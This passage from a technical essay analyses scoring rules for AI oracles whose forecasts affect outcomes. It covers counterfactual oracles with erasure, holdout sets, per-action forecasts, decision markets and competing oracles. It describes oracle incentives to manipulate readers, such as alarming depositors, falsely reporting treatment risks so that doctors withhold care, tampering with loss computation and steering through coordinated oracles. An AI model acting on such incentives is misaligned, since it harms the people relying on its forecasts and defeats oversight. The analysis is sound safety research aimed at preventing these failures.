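The figures for sign are more relevant than these rankings, which compare paths, because an oracle compares reports. If the twin effect of switching from the default to some report has the wrong sign, an oracle that relies on that effect to choose between the two will choose the wrong one.

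Le and colleagues also give a partial check that uses only identifiable quantities. Under either definition, data can determine the sum of the effects along the two routes. In the bank example, the warning raises the uncut score from 1.56 to 4.16, a total effect of 2.60. The twin effect is 0.92 for the use route and 1.92 for the influence route, a total of 2.84. The difference of 0.24 means that at least one twin effect differs from the original by 0.12 or more. But the check can miss most of the error. Here the two errors have opposite signs and largely cancel, although their sizes add up to at least 1.2 for any possible overlap.

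*General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) extends recanting twins to more general changes in a treatment. It describes this difference in totals as a measure of how much the witness complicates the analysis. The difference is zero whenever there is no witness, but in Le and colleagues' simulations its size did not predict disagreements over sign or ranking.

Díaz calls these measures descriptive and writes that they "do not tell us about actions that would yield different outcomes". A researcher can use one to test whether a causal path exists. An oracle's objective is used to choose between reports, which is a prescriptive task, and Díaz did not propose the measures for that purpose.

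### Sending information along one path

Díaz explains his approach with audit studies, in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. This changes the information the employer receives without changing the applicants' attributes. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, develop a similar idea into what they call a path intervention. They divide each causal mechanism into the information that arrives along its incoming edges and how it processes that information.

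A path intervention adds a second copy of each variable on the chosen path. The new value of the cause travels only from copy to copy, and every other input comes from the original variables. Each copy also has fresh random terms with the same distribution as the original ones. One of Gong and Zhu's worked examples has the same graph as the bank example, with the report affecting withdrawal, withdrawal affecting both failure and the score, and failure affecting the score. If $\tilde a$ is the copied withdrawal decision, $F$ is whether the bank fails and $r'$ is the report that the oracle actually sends, their formula becomes

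$$P(\tilde S=s)=\sum_{\tilde a,f,a,r'}P(s\mid\tilde a,f)\,P(\tilde a\mid r)\,P(f\mid a)\,P(a\mid r')\,P(r').$$

Each factor involves only one report at a time, so experiments can measure them all. If the oracle sends the bulletin every week, the warning scores 1.472 and the bulletin 0.552, the same as their random-draw scores.

Gong and Zhu present their method's ability to handle a recanting witness as an advantage. They find it odd that recording an extra variable can make an effect unidentifiable under the usual criterion, since more information ought to help. But their method avoids this problem by giving the copied depositor fresh random terms, which makes her response to the warning independent of the real depositor's response to the bulletin, whereas the original objective concerns two responses of the same person. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden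 Recanting Witnesses*, warn that treating repeated mentions of the witness as independent draws would "sever the intra-individual correlation structure".

The term $P(r')$ causes a further problem for an oracle. It makes the bank's default condition depend on which reports the oracle usually sends, so the same evidence can sustain either of two reporting habits. Suppose a sounder bank fails with probability 0.05 if the depositor stays and 0.35 if she withdraws. If the oracle always sends the bulletin, the bank fails with probability 0.14 and a withdrawal is worth −0.32, so the oracle has no reason to start sending warnings. If it always sends the warning, the bank fails with probability 0.29 and a withdrawal is worth 1.48, so the oracle has no reason to stop.

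Farquhar and colleagues interpret decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, as a policy baseline whose default is a fresh sample from the agent's own policy. Applied to the bank, that baseline would have the same two stable habits. A designer can avoid them by fixing $r'$ at the bulletin.

### Choosing the report with the best worst case

A designer who wants to keep the original objective can calculate the range of possible scores for each report and choose the report with the highest minimum. The warning could score as low as 0.80, while the bulletin is certain to score 1.56, so this rule selects the bulletin.

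The rule also protects against the overestimates that a search through many wordings tends to select. If the bounds are correct, a wording chosen for its minimum can't score less than that minimum. But the designer has to estimate the bounds from data. Le and colleagues, who derive bounds on the gap between twin and original effects, note that such bounds are not smooth functions of the data, which makes the accuracy of the estimates harder to establish.

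The worst-case rule also favours the default report. The default's score is known exactly because it involves only one response from each depositor. Whenever another report's range includes that score, that report's minimum is lower, so an oracle with this rule would send the default bulletin in every undecided case. A rule that minimises the largest possible loss from choosing wrongly can lead to a different choice. If the penalty for withdrawing from a surviving bank were 1 point instead of 2, the warning would score between 1.40 and 2.28 and the bulletin 1.68. The worst-case rule would still choose the bulletin, but the second rule would choose the warning, which could lose at most 0.28 points, compared with 0.60 for the bulletin.

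Better data can narrow the range. The possible overlaps satisfy

$$\max(0,\,p+p_0-1)\;\le\;s\;\le\;\min(p,\,p_0).$$

If $p$ and $p_0$ add up to less than 1, the lower limit is zero and the width of the range is the smaller of the two. Otherwise the width is 1 minus the larger. In both cases it equals the smallest of the four response probabilities:

$$\min(p,\;p_0,\;1-p,\;1-p_0).$$

In the bank example, these are 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, so the width is 0.2. Multiplying the width by the interaction of 4.8 gives 0.96, the distance from 0.80 to 1.76.

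The range therefore shrinks towards zero as readers become more predictable. Suppose the designer could sort depositors into groups so narrow that one of the reports had the same effect on 99 per cent of each group. The overlap in each group could then vary by at most 0.01, and the score by 0.048. But the designer would need a detailed model of each depositor, including whatever affects her mood that week. The same model would show which wording would alarm each depositor, which would make the oracle better at manipulating her. The oracle would still have an incentive to get her to withdraw whenever that raised its score, because her decision lies on the use route.

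A designer can sometimes do without such a model, because only one of the four probabilities has to be small. If the bulletin alarmed 1 per cent of depositors, the overlap could be at most 0.01, even if nobody could tell who those depositors were. The hospital manager who never opens the ward after a bulletin is the extreme case. Such a default is harder to find for people already nervous about their bank, since they may react to any message or to the absence of one.

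### Proxies for hidden beliefs

The designer could also stop trying to measure the route through the witness and instead measure a path that avoids it. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of whether good prenatal care prevents premature births by preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Smoking is a recanting witness because care can persuade women to stop, and smoking affects both pre-eclampsia and premature birth. Earlier analyses had found that care seemed to increase premature births through pre-eclampsia, possibly because withdrawal symptoms after quitting smoking make pre-eclampsia worse. Bai and colleagues isolate the path from care to pre-eclampsia to premature birth, excluding every path through smoking.

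Their calculation sets smoking to the value it would have under one level of care throughout, so smoking never has to take two values at once. The remaining difficulty is that unrecorded causes, such as exposure to violence or racism, may affect all of these variables. Proximal methods address this with proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about an unrecorded one.

Wu and colleagues adapt the method to cases where the witness is hidden, as a reader's belief usually is. Suppose the hospital's forecast also goes to software that books temporary nurses. The manager's belief affects those bookings, because she can override them, and affects waiting times through her decision about the ward. An analyst who ignored her belief could mistake its influence on waiting times for an effect of the bookings. With suitable proxies, the analyst could use the method to determine how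 much the forecast shortens waits through the software's own response, holding the manager's belief at the value it would have after one particular report.

The method needs two proxies for the manager's belief. The first, perhaps the time she spends reading the forecast, may depend directly on the report but must otherwise be related to the bookings and waiting times only through her belief. The second, perhaps her answer to a later survey, may be directly related to waiting times but must depend on the report and the bookings only through her belief. The proxies must also be detailed enough to distinguish her possible beliefs. When all the variables are discrete, each proxy needs at least as many categories as there are beliefs, so a yes-or-no survey answer could distinguish only two. Both papers also assume cross-world independence.

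In a simpler case, a designer who knows a proxy's error rates can use them to recover the true value. Suppose a survey correctly identifies 90 per cent of alarmed depositors and wrongly labels 10 per cent of calm ones as alarmed. If 34 per cent of depositors appear alarmed after the bulletin, the true share $x$ satisfies $0.9x+0.1(1-x)=0.34$, so $x$ is 0.3. In a proximal method, the designer doesn't need to know the error rates because there is a second proxy.

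None of this helps when the use route runs through the witness. In the bank example, the depositor's decision to withdraw was already observable. Perfect proxies for depositors' beliefs would show how many depositors each report alarms, which the designer already knew. They would not show how many depositors would be alarmed whichever report they saw.

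## Separating the use of a forecast from its influence

The substitutes for the original score change only how it treats the depositor, who is still on both routes. A designer can also change the situation by controlling who reads a forecast, what it is about, or what anyone can do with it. Then no variable has to take two unknown values, though some of these changes remove any reward for usefulness.

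### Scoring only unread forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe the procedure behind the counterfactual oracle. Operators ask about a quantity $F$ and the oracle gives an answer $o$. With a small probability, a random device then erases the answer before anyone reads it. In that case, an automatic system waits for the true value of $F$ and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule $S$, whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of $F$. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after the shutdown.

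Let $E$ be the event of an erasure, and let $I_E$ be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The average reward for an answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[I_E\,S(F,o)]=P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E].$$

The oracle cannot change $P(E)$, and an erased answer cannot affect $F$ because nobody reads it. The oracle's best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$. In the bank example, the operators would send the routine bulletin in place of an erased forecast, so the oracle would report a 32 per cent chance of failure.

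*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) draws separate graphs for two modes. In "read mode" the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads into it. In "reward mode" nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The depositor responds to one message each week, and her response affects the score only when that message is the bulletin. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts a world with readers and a world without them in one diagram, and the reward depends only on the world without readers. No kept path runs through the depositor who reads the forecast, so she cannot be a recanting witness.

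This is the accuracy-only score described earlier, and it does not reward the oracle for helping anyone. If the designer also rewarded benefit in the weeks with real reports, the total would be an additive score, which can favour alarming as many depositors as possible.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network with erasures to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people read it, a company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because publishing a forecast that was correct for the erased case raised the profit by 30 per cent.

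Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the procedure in machine learning terms. An erased week is a training example, and its outcome is the label, which the oracle's output does not influence. Training weeks are selected at random after the forecast, so the oracle cannot treat them differently from other weeks. Dai quotes Paul Christiano's argument that a learner that behaves well on the selected cases must therefore behave well on the rest. This argument covers the oracle's accuracy about unread weeks, but an honest forecast can still start a bank run when people read it.

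In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with the physical machine that calculates the loss. Dai had written that a simple, secure comparison between forecast and label would rule this out, but later noted a change of mind. Dai also lists problems that erasure does not address, such as training that produces a system with a goal other than accuracy on the current question.

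Another problem arises when several oracles forecast the same thing. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to put an erased question to a second oracle, and a commenter on Dai's post worries about separate groups whose oracles have unrelated erasures. Suppose the hospital has two oracles, each with a 1 per cent chance of erasure, and the manager opens the ward if she reads "high" from either. If both report "high" every week, then when one forecast is erased, she almost always opens the ward because of the other. On the Friday with a 20 per cent chance of a bad week, an erased "high" scores $0.99+0.01\times0.2=0.992$ on average, and an erased "normal" scores 0.008. Training therefore rewards each oracle for continuing to report "high", although neither is scored on its own influence. Erasing both forecasts in the same weeks would prevent this.

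### The cost of withholding forecasts

A hospital that erased one Friday forecast in fifty would score about one forecast a year. The operators also have to learn the answer without acting on the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle can usefully forecast whether a medical treatment will work only if the operators also test the treatment when the forecast is erased.

Medical statisticians have proposed a similar procedure for risk scores. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggested withholding the score from some patients, and *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, by Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), developed the idea. In one of their examples, doctors give aspirin to women with a high risk score for pre-eclampsia. This prevents some cases, so a new score based on these women's records would underestimate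 the risk. Nobody calculates a score for women in a randomly chosen holdout set, and doctors follow the best practice available without one. Statisticians then use the outcomes in this group to update the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that records of women who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute.

Women in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, and some may develop pre-eclampsia as a result. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that omitting this group is often unethical, because the alternatives make the score inaccurate for the whole population. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that a holdout set can keep the total cost for $N$ patients from growing faster than $N^{2/3}$, so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the cost.

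*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes an oracle for which erasures happen only in its planning model. Operators then never have to withhold a real forecast, but the model has to predict what readers would do without one. In the bank example, records covering only weeks with warnings would not show that the bulletin alarms 30 per cent of depositors.

### A forecast about a world without readers

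Suppose the operators publish the 32 per cent forecast and, like the warning, it alarms 80 per cent of depositors. The banks then fail 52 per cent of the time, so a forecast that is correct for weeks when nobody reads it is 20 percentage points too low once somebody does.

This gap illustrates Heitzig's objection that such a forecast describes the wrong world. He objects to the counterfactual questions that he attributes to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, among others. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues want a system that understands the world without preferring any particular future. Heitzig would rather ask what will happen after someone has read the answer, although he accepts that this question usually has several self-consistent answers.

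How much the objection matters depends on what readers can do. If a withdrawal raises the chance of failure by $\delta$, and a published forecast raises the share of depositors who withdraw from $p_0$ to $p$, the forecast is too low by

$$\delta\,(p-p_0).$$

In the bank example this is $0.4\times0.5=0.2$. If a withdrawal raised the chance of failure by only 2 percentage points, the forecast would be 1 point too low, and no wording could make the error larger than 2 points. For a question that readers cannot affect, Heitzig's method gives the same answer as an ordinary forecast.

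When the effect is large, the operators can estimate it by comparing weeks when the forecast was published with weeks when it was erased. They could then publish both failure rates, 32 per cent if nobody reads the forecast and 52 per cent if people do. But the pair is itself a new message, and if it alarmed 90 per cent of depositors, the failure rate would be 56 per cent. The correction is reliable only for messages similar to those the operators have already tried.

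Sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that warnings about future risks should be self-negating, meaning that people act on them and the harm does not occur. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it, in a system where higher scores lead to more treatment. A score of 30 per cent might be self-consistent because it prompts just enough treatment to reduce the risk to 30 per cent. If the amount of treatment is proportional to the score, a score of 50 per cent, the risk without treatment, would prompt five sixths of the full treatment and reduce the risk to about 17 per cent. The 50 per cent score would turn out to be wrong, but it would be better for the patient, at least if treatment has few drawbacks.

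This defence does not help the depositor much. Her bank fails 60 per cent of the time if she withdraws and 20 per cent if she stays, and the 32 per cent forecast averages over what depositors do after a bulletin. To decide, she needs a separate forecast for each action. According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, this would also remove the report's influence on the outcome. Heitzig's own remedy is a set of probabilities, but every set his method allows includes the forecast for a reader who receives no information.

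### Keeping the forecast from those who affect the outcome

The operators could hide the forecast from some people every week, instead of from everyone in some weeks. Suppose a deposit insurer receives the forecast and uses it to decide whether to set aside cash for payouts, while depositors receive only the bulletin. The banks fail 32 per cent of the time, which matches the forecast.

Suppose the insurer's preparation, like the depositor's withdrawal earlier, is worth 10 if the bank fails and −2 if it survives. Its average value is then 1.84, the same value that the random-draw objective gave a withdrawal. Here 1.84 is the true average, because the insurer's decision doesn't affect whether the bank fails. The designer can measure this benefit directly and combine it with accuracy in any way, including by multiplying the two.

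Nobody seems to have stated the graphical condition for this arrangement, but it follows from the definition of a recanting witness. The real graph must contain no directed path from the report to the outcome. There can then be no recanting witness, because one requires a cut edge and there is no influence path to cut.

Even when the people who affect the outcome see the report, separate edges to the two groups of readers can make the score measurable, as in the example of the founder and her investors. But cutting an edge in the score does not stop anyone from reacting to the report, so Heitzig's objection applies again.

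If the forecast leaks, the graph again contains a path from the report to the outcome. Someone at the insurer might warn a friend, or depositors might see the insurer's staff arriving at the bank and guess why. Market prices can also reveal a forecast. If a fund learns of it and sells the bank's shares, depositors will see the price fall.

Rare leaks have little effect on accuracy. If depositors learn of the forecast in one week out of ten and react as they would to the warning, the failure rate is 52 per cent in weeks with a leak, but the overall rate rises only from 32 to 34 per cent. A leak does, however, raise the value of the insurer's preparation that week from 1.84 to $0.52\times10-0.48\times2=4.24$. If two reports lead to the same preparation, training on this benefit will therefore favour the report that makes the preparation more conspicuous. Cutting the path from the insurer's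 action to the depositors would remove this incentive, but it would also make the insurer's action a recanting witness, because the benefit depends on what the insurer actually does, while the bank would have to respond to what the insurer would have done by default.

The insurer can make leaks less likely by preparing in private, or by sending staff to randomly chosen banks every week so that a visit reveals nothing. The hospital manager can also commit on Thursday to opening or closing the ward, so that a nursing agency can use Friday's forecast without affecting her decision. These arrangements keep information from people who might want it. Depositors who would have withdrawn after a warning may lose their savings, much as patients in a holdout set go without a risk score.

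### Questions that readers cannot affect

Even when everyone will see the forecast, the designer can choose what it is about. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose correct answers do not depend on whether anybody knows them. Next week's weather is one example, and so is the height of a river if nobody who reads the forecast controls a dam.

Sometimes a designer can replace an unsuitable question with one about an earlier cause. The hospital's oracle could forecast next week's level of illness instead of admissions. On the Friday with a 20 per cent chance of a bad week, a forecast of "bad" is correct with probability 0.2 whether or not the manager opens the ward. Because the oracle's report does not affect the level of illness, the hospital can reward both accuracy and shorter waits without a recanting witness.

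The reward for shorter waits can still encourage exaggeration. If an open ward adds $v$ to the score of a correct forecast, and the manager opens it only after "bad", then "bad" scores $0.2(1+v)$ and "normal" scores 0.8, so the oracle does best by exaggerating whenever $v$ is above 3. The hospital also needs a measure of illness that the manager cannot affect. City-wide laboratory tests might work, but her decision could change a count of patients on the ward. The manager still has to work out for herself how many patients a bad week will bring.

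The bank's oracle could similarly report the quality of the bank's loans at the end of last month. This would help a depositor who is worried about bad loans, but not one who mainly fears a run. Other depositors cause a run, so she can't determine whether one will happen from facts about last month's loans. The same limitation applies to other outcomes that consist mostly of readers' own decisions, such as whether the manager will open her ward.

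Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow some questions whose outcomes readers affect, provided that giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They call such questions top answer preserving. Suppose an oracle has to name the likeliest of three banks to fail, and scores 1 if that bank fails. If it names none, their chances of failure are 32, 25 and 10 per cent. If naming any bank adds 20 percentage points, the first bank remains the best answer. But if the third bank's depositors are so nervous that naming it adds 50 points, that bank becomes the best answer, although it would otherwise be the safest. Even when the best answer is preserved, naming a bank makes it more likely to fail.

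In this design, the oracle must choose from a list of answers the designer considers safe. The bank's oracle might have only the bulletin and one fixed warning, so it could not search a hundred wordings for the most alarming. Combining answers can undermine this protection. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two oracles that each provide half of a ten-bit answer. Each half has only 32 possible values, but together they can form 1,024 messages, some of which may be dangerous.

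Another option is to limit what readers can do with a forecast. Suppose depositors can withdraw only a tenth of their savings, and this reduces the effect of a withdrawal on the chance of failure from 40 percentage points to 4. The unread forecast would then be wrong by 2 points instead of 20, but nine tenths of each depositor's savings would remain in a bank that might fail. Similarly, the hospital manager could fix the ward's schedule in advance and use the forecast only to order medicines. Her orders would not affect admissions, but the hospital would lose the shorter waits it pays for.

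### Forecasts that operate machinery

A designer can remove the human reader, for example by having a forecast of high water open a floodgate automatically. Neither route then passes through a person's beliefs, so nobody has to believe two things at once. The gate may still be on both routes, but it follows a known rule. The designer can work out what it would do after any two reports, which no experiment could reveal about a depositor. If the oracle forecasts only the water arriving from upstream, which the gate cannot affect, there is no influence route.

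However, the forecast itself now operates the gate. Suppose the oracle forecasts whether the fields below a dam will flood. A forecast of "flood" opens the gate to relieve the dam, and an open gate always floods the fields. If the designer scores the forecasts against what happens, the oracle can be correct every week by always forecasting "flood". The hospital originally had the same problem, but here there is no manager who might notice that every forecast is the same.

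Erasure would remove the incentive, but the operators would sometimes have to leave the gate shut when the forecast gave them reason to open it. They could do this safely in a simulation, and water flow is probably easier to simulate than depositors' reactions.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keep such decisions outside the predictor. In their design, separate code called a scaffold decides whether to release an answer or take an action. A guardrail compares the predicted chance of a particular harm if the scaffold goes ahead with the chance if it abstains, and blocks the action when the difference in log-odds is above a threshold. For example, publishing the bank warning instead of the bulletin raises the chance of failure from 32 to 52 per cent, a difference of

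$$\ln\frac{0.52}{0.48}-\ln\frac{0.32}{0.68}\approx0.83.$$

A threshold of 0.5 would block the warning and a threshold of 1 would allow it. Each probability concerns only one report, so experiments can check both.

Bengio and colleagues' safety argument concerns harmful goals that might arise in the predictor itself. They acknowledge that somebody could still use the predictor as part of a system that acts, such as one that opens a floodgate in response to a forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a matter of degree that depends partly on a system's affordances (the actions available to it). By this measure, connecting the gate makes the whole system more of an agent even if the predictor has not changed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests restricting narrow AI agents to actions within their specialised domain and using a separate predictor to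 check whether a proposed action could cause harm. For the floodgate, the designer might set a maximum opening and have a second model estimate the damage downstream before the gate moves.

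## Forecasts for each action the reader might take

A designer can also keep the same readers and event but change the question from "what will happen?" to "what would happen if you took each of these actions?" Climate scientists already do this when they forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions. The bank's oracle would report a 60 per cent chance of failure if the depositor withdraws and a 20 per cent chance if she stays. Unlike the unread forecast of 32 per cent, these figures stay correct however many depositors withdraw, because each applies to only one decision.

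They are also more useful to her. If she stays, the risk to her savings is 20 per cent. The 52 per cent failure rate after a published warning would overstate that risk, because that rate includes failures that withdrawals cause. She can also see from the 60 per cent figure how much her withdrawal would endanger the bank.

### An action with only one value

Let $f_a$ be the forecast for action $a$, and let $Y(a)$ be the outcome if the depositor takes that action. The average score for accuracy about $a$ is

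$$\sum_y s(f_a,y)\,P\big(Y(a)=y\big).$$

This formula includes neither her response to the warning nor her response to the bulletin. The question specifies her action, so the calculation never assumes that she withdraws in one part and stays in another. Nobody seems to have described these forecasts in terms of recanting witnesses, but the point follows directly from the criterion.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the exact condition under which a designer who knows only the causal graph can be certain that a correct forecast of this kind exists. Every causal path from the forecast to the outcome must pass through the action, and the action and the outcome must share no hidden cause. In the paper's example, officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many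 Covid-19 cases above one half, and distancing always prevents the cases. No single forecast can then be correct, but the pair "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do.

Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, defend such forecasts with a case based on a Pittsburgh study. A model predicted that asthmatic patients had a low risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors who used the model to admit only high-risk patients would have sent the asthmatics home. Separate forecasts for each kind of treatment would have revealed the mistake. They would also have helped the cancer patients discussed earlier, whose doctors needed to know which patients would live longer with radiotherapy than without it, rather than which would live longest.

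The oracle has to learn what the action causes, which may differ from what usually accompanies it. Suppose half of all banks are weak. A weak bank has an 80 per cent chance of failing after a withdrawal and a 40 per cent chance otherwise. A sound bank has a 40 per cent chance of failing after a withdrawal and never fails otherwise. The average chance of failure is still 60 per cent with a withdrawal and 20 per cent without one. If rumours lead 90 per cent of depositors at weak banks to withdraw, but only 10 per cent at sound ones, past records will show failure rates of 76 per cent after withdrawals and 4 per cent otherwise. A depositor who relied on the 4 per cent figure would leave her money in a bank with a 20 per cent chance of failing.

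### Steering the reader towards the predictable action

The formula gives a score for every action, but the depositor takes only one. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that nobody can check the forecasts for the other actions, and that this can make some actions worth more to the forecaster than others.

Squared error shows why. If an event has probability $p$ and the oracle reports $f$, its expected loss is

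$$(f-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

An honest report removes only the first term. The second leaves a loss of 0.09 for an event with probability 0.9 and 0.25 for one with probability 0.5. An oracle that optimizes for low loss therefore prefers that its reader choose the more predictable action.

*Joint Scoring Rules* gives an example from intensive care. Patients die with probability 0.9 without extra care and 0.2 with it, and doctors choose whichever option has the lower forecast probability of death. If the oracle reports both probabilities accurately, the patients get the extra care and the oracle's expected loss is 0.16. If it falsely reports 0.95 for patients with extra care, the doctors withhold the care and the expected loss falls to 0.09. Seventy more patients in every hundred then die, but the only forecast anyone can check is the one for patients without extra care, which is correct.

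In the bank example, the oracle would misreport the figure that people do check. Its loss is 0.24 if the depositor withdraws and 0.16 if she stays, so it scores better if she stays. Given her payoffs, she withdraws when the risk of staying is above one sixth. Reporting 15 per cent instead of 20 persuades her to stay and adds only $0.05^2=0.0025$ to the oracle's loss. Here the false report protects the bank, but only because a bank that keeps its deposits is easier to predict.

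Decision markets can have a different problem, in which an expert gains by lying about one action so that the decision maker chooses another. Each expert earns the improvement he makes on the previous forecast for the action taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If he reports this, the company chooses wind and he earns nothing, because he has not improved the wind forecast. If he reports solar's chance honestly but claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company chooses solar and he expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

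In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this for a single expert whose reader always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues extended the result to readers who respond in other ways, showing that ordinary scoring rules can fail even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with market-like forecasts as a hard problem, and *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) relates it to winner-take-all forecasting contests, which encourage extreme forecasts.

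### Choosing at random

The solution that Chen and colleagues offer is for the decision maker to choose at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. An action that she takes 5 per cent of the time then has a weight of 20. If $\pi_a$ is the probability of action $a$ and $L_a$ the expected loss on its forecast, the average weighted loss is

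$$\sum_a \pi_a\,\frac{L_a}{\pi_a}=\sum_a L_a.$$

The probabilities cancel, so the oracle can't lower its expected penalty by changing them. In the intensive care example, honest forecasts have an expected penalty of $0.16+0.09=0.25$, however often the doctors choose each option. Falsely claiming that 95 per cent would die with extra care now adds $0.75^2=0.5625$ to that penalty.

They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant divides the mark by that chance, students expect the same grade as if the assistant had marked everything, so they have no reason to neglect any question.

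Every action needs some chance of being chosen, because a forecast for an action with no chance never affects the score. If two oracles disagreed only about such an action, they would expect the same score from any given report. The same report would therefore be best for both, even though it could be honest for at most one of them.

The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take an action she knows to be bad. If doctors withhold extra care from a random 5 per cent of patients, 23.5 in every hundred die instead of 20. Withholding it from a random one in a thousand reduces the harm to 7 extra deaths per 10,000 patients, but each untreated case then has a weight of 1,000, and the hospital needs about 5,000 patients to observe five such cases. Few doctors would agree to either policy, and the oracle would have a weaker incentive to report honestly if it predicted that they might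 not follow through.

The method also requires the designer to know the probabilities. The designer can know them if a hospital assigns treatments by lottery, but a depositor makes her own decision. Boeken and colleagues note that it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the weights without bias in such cases.

Their alternative is to subtract the part of the loss that no forecaster could avoid. If $n_a$ patients with the same forecast receive treatment $a$, and a share $\hat p_a$ of them die, the corrected loss is

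$$(\hat p_a-f_a)^2-\frac{\hat p_a(1-\hat p_a)}{n_a-1}.$$

On average this equals $(p_a-f_a)^2$, where $p_a$ is the true chance of death, so an honest oracle has an average loss of zero whichever treatment the doctors choose. It no longer gains by steering them, but it isn't penalized for doing so. The false claim about extra care would also go unpenalized, because the doctors would never test it. The correction needs at least two similar cases for every treatment used, so it cannot help with a single event such as one company's launch.

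### Rewarding the result

A decision maker who will not choose actions at random can ask the oracle for a recommendation and reward it for the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied this method with one expert whose advice is always followed. They found that the score can give the expert a positive reason to reveal the best action and its expected benefit, but no other details of the forecast. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would sometimes lead the expert to recommend an action with a predictable outcome, such as a plan that is certain to fail, over a good one.

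All the scores that work amount to letting the oracle buy shares in the decision maker's project. Suppose a share pays 1 if the patient survives, and the oracle can buy any fraction of a share. Once it has bought a fraction $q$, the next small piece costs $q$ per share. If it recommends extra care, it expects a share to pay 0.8 on average, so it buys 0.8 of a share and makes an average profit of $0.8^2/2=0.32$. If it recommends no extra care, it buys only 0.1 of a share and makes an average of 0.005. It therefore recommends the care, and the amount it buys reveals the chance of survival.

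Boeken and colleagues show how the decision maker can learn more than this if she knows that the best action is clearly better than the others. Suppose she knows that the options differ by more than 0.5 in the chance of survival. She can then add a bonus of up to half a point for accuracy about the chosen option. An honest recommendation of extra care scores $0.8+0.5\times0.84=1.22$, while the more predictable option scores at most $0.1+0.5\times0.91=0.555$. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, which covers every possible belief, including those under which two options are almost equally good.

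Nothing has to take two values under these scores, because the designer keeps the whole route from recommendation to result. But the oracle has a reason to raise the measured benefit in any way it can. If the hospital counts only deaths on its own wards, the oracle gains by recommending that doctors discharge dying patients. *Joint Scoring Rules* objects that people often cannot specify what they value, and that an outcome can change their values or their ability to report them. The decision maker can rate the result that occurs instead of writing down her values in advance, but her rating has to be reliable even when the oracle's advice has influenced it.

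### Two oracles in competition

Rubi Hudson, who wrote *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes asking two or more oracles for forecasts of every action and scoring each on how much more accurate it is than the others. With two oracles, the scores for the chosen action are

$$S_1=s(f_{1,a},y)-s(f_{2,a},y),\qquad S_2=-S_1.$$

If both oracles are honest, both score zero on average. Steering the doctors towards a more predictable treatment makes both forecasts more accurate, so neither oracle gains an advantage.

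Hudson's method also needs a rule for when the oracles disagree. One rule that works is to believe the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both oracles falsely claim that 95 per cent of patients would die with extra care. The doctors withhold it and both oracles score zero. If one oracle switches to the true figure of 20 per cent, the doctors provide the care and that oracle beats the other by 0.5625, so the shared lie is unstable. An oracle that makes a bad option look good also loses, because the doctors choose that option and the other oracle's forecast for it is more accurate.

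The proof assumes that the oracles know the same true probabilities and choose their best responses to one another. The decision maker then takes her preferred action every time and gets an honest forecast of its outcome. The oracles have no reason to lie about the other actions, but no strong reason to be accurate about them. If she wants accurate forecasts for those too, she can randomise among the actions she finds acceptable, without risking a disastrous one. Hudson also proves that a scoring rule that treats outcomes alike can achieve this only if the oracles' scores add up to a constant.

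Steering can return when the oracles have different information. Suppose both oracles know that 35 per cent of patients die under treatment B. The first knows that 40 per cent die under treatment A, while the second believes the figure is 60 per cent. If both report honestly, the doctors choose B and both oracles score zero. If the first instead reports 34 per cent for A, the doctors choose A, and it scores $0.20^2-0.06^2=0.0364$. It gains by steering the doctors to the worse treatment because it knows more about that treatment than its rival does. Hudson lists different information as an open theoretical problem.

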